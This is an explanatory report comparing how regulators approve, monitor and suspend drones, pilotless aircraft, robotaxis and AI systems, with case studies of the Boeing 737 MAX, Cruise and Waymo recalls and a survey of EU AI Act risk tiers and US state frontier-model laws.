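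Over a suburb, the FAA's approach resembles the European system, under which the designer of a 25 kg delivery drone may be able to declare compliance at SAIL III. The two differ more over a dense city, where EASA would examine the drone and issue a design verification report or even a type certificate. The FAA would examine the company more closely but still rely on the manufacturer's declaration for the drone. A well-run company could therefore fly a badly designed drone over a city centre under the FAA's approach, and might not discover the fault until one crashed.

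The proposal's reporting rules would partly make up for this. Operators would report the flight hours of each drone, along with losses of control, unplanned landings, malfunctions that took a drone into an unauthorised area, and property damage of more than $500. The FAA could divide losses of control by flight hours to find how often each model fails. Authorities that use SORA do not normally measure this rate. A company might leave out incidents that nobody else saw, so the FAA would need to compare the reports with the flight logs that operators must keep.

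### Which aircraft gives way

Today a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. The FAA proposes to reverse this for some Part 108 flights. In FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment, the agency describes a "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft" with four exceptions. The drone would still have to yield if the crewed aircraft:

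- was broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a radio system that sends out an aircraft's satellite position about once a second, or an approved alternative
- was in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports
- was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- was over a Category 5 area

The dispute is mostly about low-flying aircraft in the countryside. Crop dusters, gliders and some helicopters need not carry ADS-B outside the airspace that requires it. The pilot of a crop duster without it would have to see a delivery drone and give way to it. If the crop duster flew at 140 knots and the drone approached head-on at its top speed, they would close at about 117 metres per second. A pilot who spotted the drone 500 metres away would have just over four seconds to avoid it.

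Under the FAA's proposed rule, only drones flying in Class B or C airspace or over Category 5 areas would have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Elsewhere, a drone might not detect a crop duster, and avoiding a collision could depend entirely on the crop duster's pilot seeing the drone while spraying a field. The National Agricultural Aviation Association says in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft.

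More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters doubted that crewed aircraft could yield, and others feared confusion if the rule changed from one area to the next. Some objected instead that even the limited detection requirement would need expensive equipment of unproven value. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost. In January 2026 it asked for comments on cheaper portable devices, including whether they could warn a pilot when they stopped working.

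Portable beacons would help, but a drone that relies only on broadcasts would still fail to detect some aircraft. GAO notes that a 2018 law prevents the FAA from requiring ADS-B Out on some military aircraft, and that the FAA can let police and security flights switch it off. Most BVLOS waivers the FAA has approved rely on receiving ADS-B. General aviation groups told GAO that the safest approach for now was to add a second detection method, such as a camera, microphones or ground radar. The extra equipment can make a small drone heavier, which creates another risk.

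A more basic flaw, according to CSIS, is that population density is a poor guide to whether a drone will meet another aircraft, though it is a sensible guide to what a falling drone might hit. Farmland, for example, has few residents but may have a lot of low-flying traffic in the spraying season. SORA avoids this mistake by scoring ground risk and air risk separately. CSIS recommends requiring drones to detect other aircraft independently wherever they are reasonably likely to meet aircraft that do not broadcast their position. This seems better than the FAA's proposal because it bases the equipment requirement on air traffic.

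### The EH216-S and the last approval

Part 108 excludes passengers, but China has approved a pilotless aircraft to carry them. EHang's EH216-S is a small electric aircraft with two seats and no passenger controls. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) approved it in stages.

| Date | Approval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | Type certificate | The design |
| 21 December 2023 | Airworthiness certificate | An individual aircraft |
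| 7 April 2024 | Production certificate | EHang's manufacturing |
| 28 March 2025 | Air operator certificates | Two operators, in Guangzhou and Hefei |

The operator certificates appeared to complete the process. According to the Guangzhou Municipal Government, they allow paid passenger flights in approved areas, so neither operator may open a route across its city without approval. AviationPros' *EHang's EH216-S eVTOL Operators Obtain Air Operator Certificates* (2025) reported EHang's announcement that the public would be able to buy tickets for sightseeing flights.

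Seventeen months later, in August, National Business Daily's *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (2026) reported that EHang's centre in Hefei's Luogang Park was still in trial operation. People could book a trial flight through an app, but the centre did not have approval to sell tickets to the general public. EHang's two sites had by then been running trials for about a year and a half.

EHang's founder, Hu Huazhi, blamed the latest delay on a serious accident in late June involving a light sport aircraft with a pilot on board. The accident had no direct connection with EHang, but regulators became more cautious about the whole industry. EHang withdrew its 2026 revenue forecast of 600 million yuan and offered no new one. Its finance chief said the rules for commercial passenger flights were still being worked out and the start date was very uncertain.

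The flight record is encouraging but limited. EHang has flown more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026), and Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) puts the worldwide total at nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. Even 100,000 flights without a serious accident would show with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than once in about 33,000 flights. Airliners have a fatal accident about once in several million flights, so the CAAC has reason to let the service grow slowly.

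An approval is harder to defend when nobody outside the regulator can see its requirements. EHang could plan its tests for the type certificate because the CAAC had agreed the requirements with it in advance, but the company cannot plan for a decision that depends partly on another manufacturer's accident. If the CAAC wants more evidence, it could publish the number of trial flights it expects, or allow ticket sales on a few short routes first.

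### California's passenger permits

California has four robotaxi permits, which differ in whether a safety driver is in the car and whether the company may charge. The state's utilities commission, the CPUC, created the two pilot permits in 2018 and the two deployment permits in 2020. Waymo obtained all four over about four years.

| Permit | Safety driver | Fares | Waymo received it |
|---|---|---|---|
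| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | July 2019 |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | February 2022 |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | November 2022 |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | August 2023 |

For each CPUC permit, a company first needs the matching permit from the DMV. The passenger safety plan it then gives the CPUC must cover problems a driver would otherwise handle, such as a rider falling ill or a stranger climbing in at a red light.

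The ban on fares in the pilot stages gives the company a chance to find problems while it has little reason to expand, although a free ride is no safer than a paid one. None of the four permits sets a fixed fleet cap, so once a company reaches the last permit, its growth depends mainly on its operating area and its money. A fixed cap, such as the EU's original limit of 1,500 cars of each type a year, is easier to enforce but does not account for how well the cars drive.

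### Britain's passenger-service permits

British taxi, minicab and bus laws were written for vehicles with a driver who can be licensed and inspected. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a separate permit for automated passenger services, and services that hold one are exempt from those older laws. The permit specifies the area, the vehicles and the conditions, and lasts up to five years.

The permit can cover trials of vehicles still in development, so a company can start carrying passengers before its vehicle is authorised as self-driving. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026, more than a year before the full scheme.

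The main difference from California is that local authorities have a veto. If the service resembles a taxi or minicab, the company needs consent from the licensing authority in each area where it wants to operate, which in London is Transport for London. Services that resemble buses need consent where a public body controls the bus network. The government must also consult the emergency services and highway authorities that the service is likely to affect.

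### Insurance, reports, accessibility and local consent

| | Part 108 (proposed) | California robotaxis | British passenger permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | None listed in the FAA's fact sheet | Proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages | Compulsory motor insurance |
| Regular reports | Flight hours and incidents, to the FAA | Trips, including wheelchair-accessible ones, to the CPUC each quarter | Published reports on the service and the protection of passengers |
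| Accessibility | Not applicable, since no passengers fly | Companies report what they provide, with no minimum number of accessible cars | The government must consider what the service will teach about serving older and disabled people |
| Local consent | None, but the FAA approves the area | None | Required for taxi-like services and some bus-like ones |

China's interim regulation on uncrewed aircraft requires operators of micro and light drones to have liability insurance only if they fly commercially. Operators of heavier drones need it either way. The distinction for smaller drones is reasonable because insurance compensates victims, and a business is likely to fly more often than a hobbyist with the same drone.

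The $5 million in coverage that California requires would often be enough for a single crash, but it is small compared with the harm one software fault could cause across a fleet of thousands. British law makes it easier for victims to collect. If an authorised vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove what went wrong in the software, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

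Accessibility needs its own condition because a driverless car has no one to fold a wheelchair or guide a blind passenger to the door. Neither California's reports on accessibility nor Britain's duty to consider it guarantees that a wheelchair user can get a ride. Requiring a minimum share of accessible vehicles would do more to ensure this, though it would cost a company with ten cars proportionally more than one with a thousand.

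Britain's approach to local consent gives a council bargaining power, for example to keep robotaxis away from a hospital entrance, but it could also let a council protect its existing taxi drivers. In Hefei, EHang set up the local operator as a joint venture with the commission that manages the city's state-owned assets. This gives the city a financial interest in the service's success, which may be one more reason to leave the final safety decision to the CAAC.

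### Whether the conditions protect incumbents

Small operators argue that Part 108 would favour large delivery companies. According to CSIS, representatives of Amazon Prime Air and Wing sat on the committee whose 70 recommendations became the basis of the proposal. DroneXL (2026) reports that the proposal would end the BVLOS waivers under Part 107 and favour highly automated drones over manually flown ones. The Pilot Institute, a training company, warned that this would ground operators who have flown safely for years and cannot afford full automation. News organisations objected that their flights would count as aerial surveying, and that the limits on such flights would keep them out of the city areas where much of the news happens.

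DJI also objects to the proposal's requirement for an agreement between the United States and the country where a drone was made, which critics call a backdoor ban on Chinese drones. Most drones flown in the United States come from DJI, so many small businesses would have to replace their equipment. The requirement may serve national security, but it is unrelated to how likely a drone is to crash.

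The criticism is weaker against the two tiers themselves. Only seven drone operators have obtained the certificate that deliveries need today, so the existing system is already hard for newcomers to enter. Under Part 108, a new company could start with a permit, without a safety management system or a type-certified drone, and expand its fleet to as many as 100 aircraft.

A company with 100 drones would need a certificate to add another. If the extra staff and audits for the certificate cost $2 million a year, that would be about $20,000 per drone for a company with 101 drones, but only $400 per drone for a company with 5,000. A small company might stay at 100 drones for years, or sell itself to a larger one.

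The safety argument for expanding fleets in steps is still strong, because service produces evidence that testing cannot. A permitted fleet of 100 drones could collect the 300,000 clean flight hours needed at SAIL V in about a year, while 20 test drones would take five years. A fault in a fleet of 100 could also harm far fewer people than one in a fleet of thousands.

That argument supports raising the fleet limit as evidence of safety accumulates. The FAA could let a permit holder double its fleet after a set number of flight hours with few losses of control, and require a full certificate only for fleets well above 100 drones. It could also keep an approval route for pilots who fly by hand over thinly populated land, as a coalition of operators has proposed. Both changes would make it easier for small companies to grow while keeping the checks on large ones.

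## Changing, suspending and withdrawing an approval

An approval covers a design as it was when assessed, but the software and its surroundings keep changing. A robotaxi that passed its assessment in March may run different code by June, on streets with new roadworks. Authorities have to decide which changes require a new assessment, and how to restrict or stop a machine that turns out to be unsafe.

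### Which changes need a new approval

Under both EU and US aviation rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on safety-related characteristics such as weight, balance, structural strength and reliability, and major otherwise. Normally, a new reading light would be a minor change and a new flight-control function would be a major one. In the EU, a manufacturer with an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, but EASA must normally approve major ones. If a change is so extensive that the authority would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, the company needs a new type certificate.

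UN Regulation 156 applies a similar idea to vehicle software. The manufacturer must first have a process for managing updates, which the authority audits. For each update, the manufacturer records which systems it affects and whether it could change anything that a type approval relied on. The manufacturer could release new colours for the map display without asking the authority, because they would not affect an approval. If an update to the brakes could affect one, the manufacturer would have to go back to the authority, which can extend the existing approval or require a new one. Software that matters to an approval can carry an identification number, so an inspector can check whether a car is running the approved version.

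Both systems depend on the manufacturer to predict what a change will affect. This is hard when the parts of a program influence each other, and the manufacturer saves time and money if it predicts that the change will affect nothing important.

In the United States, a company can update a self-certified driving system without asking NHTSA for approval. Waymo needed an amended California permit to add a new vehicle, the Ojai, but the state's rules probably don't require a new approval for an update that changes only how a car behaves.

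### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to a type certificate that dates from 1967. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Software called MCAS countered this by moving the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down. An early version worked only at high speed and moved the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and movements of up to 2.5 degrees, and let a single sensor trigger it. The FAA staff who set pilot training requirements did not know about the extension, and the pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

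On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

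The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed the MCAS flight-control software to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, and the FAA required new pilot training. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won approval for driverless taxis in San Francisco in June 2022, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety* (2023). In August 2023 California let it charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. A Cruise car collided with a fire engine a week later, and the company halved its fleet at the request of the Department of Motor Vehicles.

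On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but it made her injuries worse because the system had not detected that she was underneath.

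Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it heard about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October.

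The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* also reports safety concerns and the failure to disclose full details. The suspension had no set length, and Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

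Two weeks later Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Correcting the pull-over manoeuvre could resolve the safety complaint but not the complaint about Cruise's honesty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

### Waymo and the school buses

No federal authority had approved Waymo's driving software when the company made a routine update, dated 20 August 2025, and neither Texas nor Georgia then required a permit like California's. The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall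 Report 25E084* (2025).

A manufacturer could easily have classed this update as a change to prediction and missed its effect on stopping for buses. Road testing might not have exposed it either. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA (2025), and the company knows of 12 citations linked to the defect over roughly two months, or about one per 1.5 million miles. A 25,000-mile test, the minimum California now requires before a company expands its area, would have had less than a 2% chance of including one. Counting violations that nobody ticketed would raise the chance somewhat.

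NHTSA learned from the news that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts that an Atlanta television station had shown the incident, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) confirms that a media report prompted the investigation, which the agency opened on 17 October. Waymo's own monitoring had picked up an event on 22 September, but the federal crash reporting order covers only crashes, and none had occurred.

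Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company finished installing a fix on 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall eight days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows an even longer gap between fix and recall in an earlier case, when Waymo recalled software in May 2025 that was older than a release from the previous November. A recall filed after the fix is installed mostly puts the defect and the company's remedy on the public record.

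The remedy did not end the violations. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes another violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had been right to stop, so this failure needed a remedy covering remote assistance as well as the driving software.

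NHTSA opened a formal query into the remedy on 9 November 2026, nearly a year after the school district had questioned it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If so, later changes may have fixed the problem that remained after the recalled software was replaced.

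### How quickly each tool worked

| Tool | Case | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash report | A Waymo car hit a child near a California school | Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later |
| Recall | Waymo and school buses | Waymo finished the fix 56 days after the first known event and filed the recall after 79 |
| Operating limits set by the company | Waymo and flooded roads | Same day |
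| Operating limits set by the authority | Waymo on California freeways | Within six days of the latest construction-zone entry, but almost six months after similar ones |
| Suspension | Cruise | 22 days after the collision, and 11 after the DMV received the full video |
| Grounding | Boeing 737 MAX, by the FAA | Three days after the second crash, and 135 after the first |

Crash reports come in quickly, but they only start the process. The child listed in the table had run out from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency opened an investigation, and the cars kept driving while it was under way.

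Operating limits can take effect before a fault is repaired. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. That day the company began keeping its cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. It decided on a recall four days later and was still developing the final remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, acknowledged the recall three weeks after the limits took effect.

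Deciding when to lift the limits is harder. In April and May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones, first in Phoenix and then in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began updating the software in June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

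The DMV then barred Waymo from California's freeways, effective 11 November, until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places the entry that prompted the order in the same week, while the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to 5 November. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The company filed a recall on 19 November with no remedy ready, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

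The order removed the dangerous part of the service and left city trips alone, so it is easier to justify than a full suspension. The DMV could reasonably have acted sooner. After the May incidents, it could have let Waymo return to freeways in stages, with a few cars and a report on every closed lane they encountered.

A full suspension makes more sense when the authority cannot tell which parts of a service are safe, or no longer trusts the company's account. Full suspensions are rare, and a California State Assembly document written before the Waymo order lists only two DMV actions against makers of driverless vehicles. No authority permanently withdrew the approval in any of the three cases. An indefinite suspension protects the public just as well and gives the company a reason to cooperate.

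### What depends on honest reporting

The less visible a defect is to outsiders, the more an authority depends on the company to describe it. Outsiders could catch Waymo's mistakes because school buses carry cameras and freeway crews can see a car in a closed lane. But evidence of the dragging was mostly in Cruise's recordings, and much of the evidence about MCAS was in Boeing's files.

Fines alone give companies a weak incentive to report honestly. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 for crash reports that left out the dragging of a pedestrian, and Cruise paid another $500,000 after admitting in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than these fines, which were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company.

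The threat of suspension can tempt a company to hide a serious crash. An authority can reduce this temptation by treating companies that promptly report defects more leniently than those that conceal them. It can also ask for more raw data and rely less on the company's interpretation. If a company had to hand over the complete recording after every injury, it would have fewer chances to cut the video short.

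Crash reporting should also cover some events that don't involve a crash. A car that passes a stopped school bus has failed at something important, even if no child is in the road. Companies could report a short list of such violation types without having to report every instance of hard braking.

### Letting manufacturers' staff certify

The FAA has long let selected employees of manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. They check test results and determine whether parts of a design comply with the rules, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

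Authorities delegate work to manufacturers because the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best, and repeating all their work would require a huge staff. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also lets the authority's specialists concentrate on novel features. Airline safety improved for decades under this system, though that does not show that delegation caused the improvement.

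The main argument against delegating certification work to a manufacturer's employees is that they work for a company that wants the certificate quickly. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of the authorised staff who responded reported undue pressure. The authority may also lose the expertise to notice what it has missed. The FAA delegated work on MCAS, a novel function, without understanding how powerful it had become. Had the FAA kept all the work, it could still have missed the danger if Boeing had withheld the same facts, so delegation was only part of the failure.

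Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face fines. The agency must review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical new features.

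These rules address the right problems but do not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had made interference with its authorised staff less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA has also varied how much it delegates. It took over issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternating weeks with the agency. If FAA inspectors keep finding faults in their weeks that Boeing's staff do not find in theirs, the agency will have good evidence for taking the work back.

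Drone designers who sign their own declarations at SAIL III have even more freedom, which is easier to accept for a 25 kg drone than for an airliner. Authorities could still inspect a random sample of declarations and the software updates that follow them, so that designers would know theirs might be checked.

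## Risk tiers in AI law

The EU's AI Act applies risk tiers to AI systems, including software that controls no machine, such as a program that marks exams. A drone's tier depends largely on who it flies over, but that can't be used to classify exam-marking software, so the Act sorts AI systems mostly by their purpose. It places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", which uses the system at work.

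### Four tiers for systems and another for models

The original text of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), creates four risk tiers. A system can belong to two of them at once, as a chatbot that interviews job applicants would.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, or inferring people's emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use the system for this |
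| High-risk | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | The provider must meet detailed requirements and assess the system before selling it |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Largely free | Spam filters, video games | Only a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI |

An AI system can be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education and policing. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside check under EU product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed this second route. Software that detects a person in a lift's doorway still counts as a safety component, but software that only shortens the wait for a lift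 no longer does unless its failure would endanger someone.

General-purpose models, which companies can build into many different systems, have separate rules. Their providers must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the provider can argue otherwise.

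A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of adjustable weights in the model by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Like a weight limit for drones, the threshold is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold.

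This tier already has some practical effect. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed their original start dates, which were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Many guides to the Act still list the original dates.

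| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

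One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

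Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years under this exemption. The exemption is less useful for software that providers regularly redesign, and it ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

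### How a conformity assessment works

Suppose that in 2028 a company wants to sell a new tool that ranks job applicants. The company must manage the tool's risks, examine the training data for bias, and test the tool's accuracy and security. The tool must keep logs and allow a person to oversee it. The company records all this in its technical documentation.

The company then carries out the assessment itself. According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, it verifies its quality management system and examines the documentation against the Act's requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

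According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers use this internal check in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), a provider can check its own system only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an independent organisation officially authorised to assess such systems. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

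| | Vehicle type approval | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks before sale | A national authority, often with a technical service | The provider |
| Evidence | Documents, and tests by the authority or its technical service | The provider's own documents and tests |
| Result | A certificate from the authority | A declaration by the provider |
| After a relevant change | The authority extends the approval or requires a new one | The provider repeats its own assessment |

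For most high-risk software, the Act resembles American self-certification for cars more than European type approval. The main difference is that the Act requires the provider to prepare prescribed documents before the sale, which an authority can later demand. These documents help an investigator who already suspects a problem, but they do less to reveal one, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the others.

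A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. New colours on the hiring tool's screen would not qualify. Extending the tool from hiring to decisions about dismissal probably would, because its purpose would change. A system may keep learning after sale without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them, although EASA's proposed rules for aviation would not allow this.

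### AI inside aircraft and vehicles

Cars, drones and ships' equipment have their own approval laws, so most of the AI Act does not apply to their AI safety components. The Act's high-risk requirements affect these products indirectly, because the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the vehicle or aviation laws. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, and the European Union's amendment extended it to more parts of aviation law. Industrial machinery moved to a similar arrangement at the same time.

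For a drone company, aviation law would govern the neural network that chooses an emergency landing spot, while the AI Act would apply directly to the software that ranks applicants for pilot jobs. An automated driving system needs type approval, but AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic is listed in Annex III of the AI Act.

This division avoids assessing one product twice and leaves the assessment to authorities that know the machines. But "take into account" is a loose instruction. The AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, while EASA's level 3B describes AI that operates with no person involved. Aviation rules will have to settle how far to relax the oversight requirement or limit that autonomy.

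The amendment also lets EU countries allow road, air or sea trials of such products before approval. A country that does so must set up a framework for trials, and the company must agree on a test plan with the authority.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three US states regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, largely regardless of how customers use them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

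California's law puts developers with annual revenue above $500 million in a higher tier. They must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This is somewhat like holding a robotaxi company to the operating limits it declares, except that no authority has to approve the framework before the developer releases a model.

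New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

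The audits address the main weakness of the other two laws, which leave outsiders to judge a developer largely by what it publishes. An auditor with access to internal records could find, for example, that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. But an annual audit does not replace an assessment before a model's release, because it may come months afterward.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though it is a reasonable basis for deciding how much paperwork to demand because it shows what a company can afford. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would not have to publish a framework under California's law, even though its model could do as much harm as a larger company's.

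### One agent in every tier

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions through software tools. Suppose an employer buys one for general office work, and it can read files, send emails and use the company's calendar. Its risk tier under the EU AI Act depends on the task.

| Task | Likely tier |
|---|---|
| Drafting minutes and booking rooms | Largely free |
| Answering customers' emails | Transparency duties |
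| Putting CVs into a common format | Outside the high-risk tier, as a narrow procedural task |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk |
| Inferring applicants' emotions from video interviews | Prohibited |

The model and the tools could be identical in all five rows. The rules for the underlying model would not change either, because they depend mainly on how much computation went into training it.

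The European Commission's *Employment* lists automated job matching and ranking among the high-risk uses. The Act has exceptions for minor tasks, but the Commission explains that they do not cover a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates reach an employer. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that human involvement, such as a manager approving each choice, does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise warns employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a person's decision. Dividing the work among several agents would not avoid the high-risk tier either, since the draft guidelines treat them together as one system.

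This reading is sensible because a manager who sees only the top ten of 400 applicants cannot correct a mistake that put the best one in 50th place.

Deciding who must carry out the conformity assessment is harder. A vendor that promotes its agent for use in hiring is the provider of a high-risk system. The law firm Freshfields notes that under the draft guidelines, a vendor can't avoid this just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, because its advertisements, instructions and technical documents also count.

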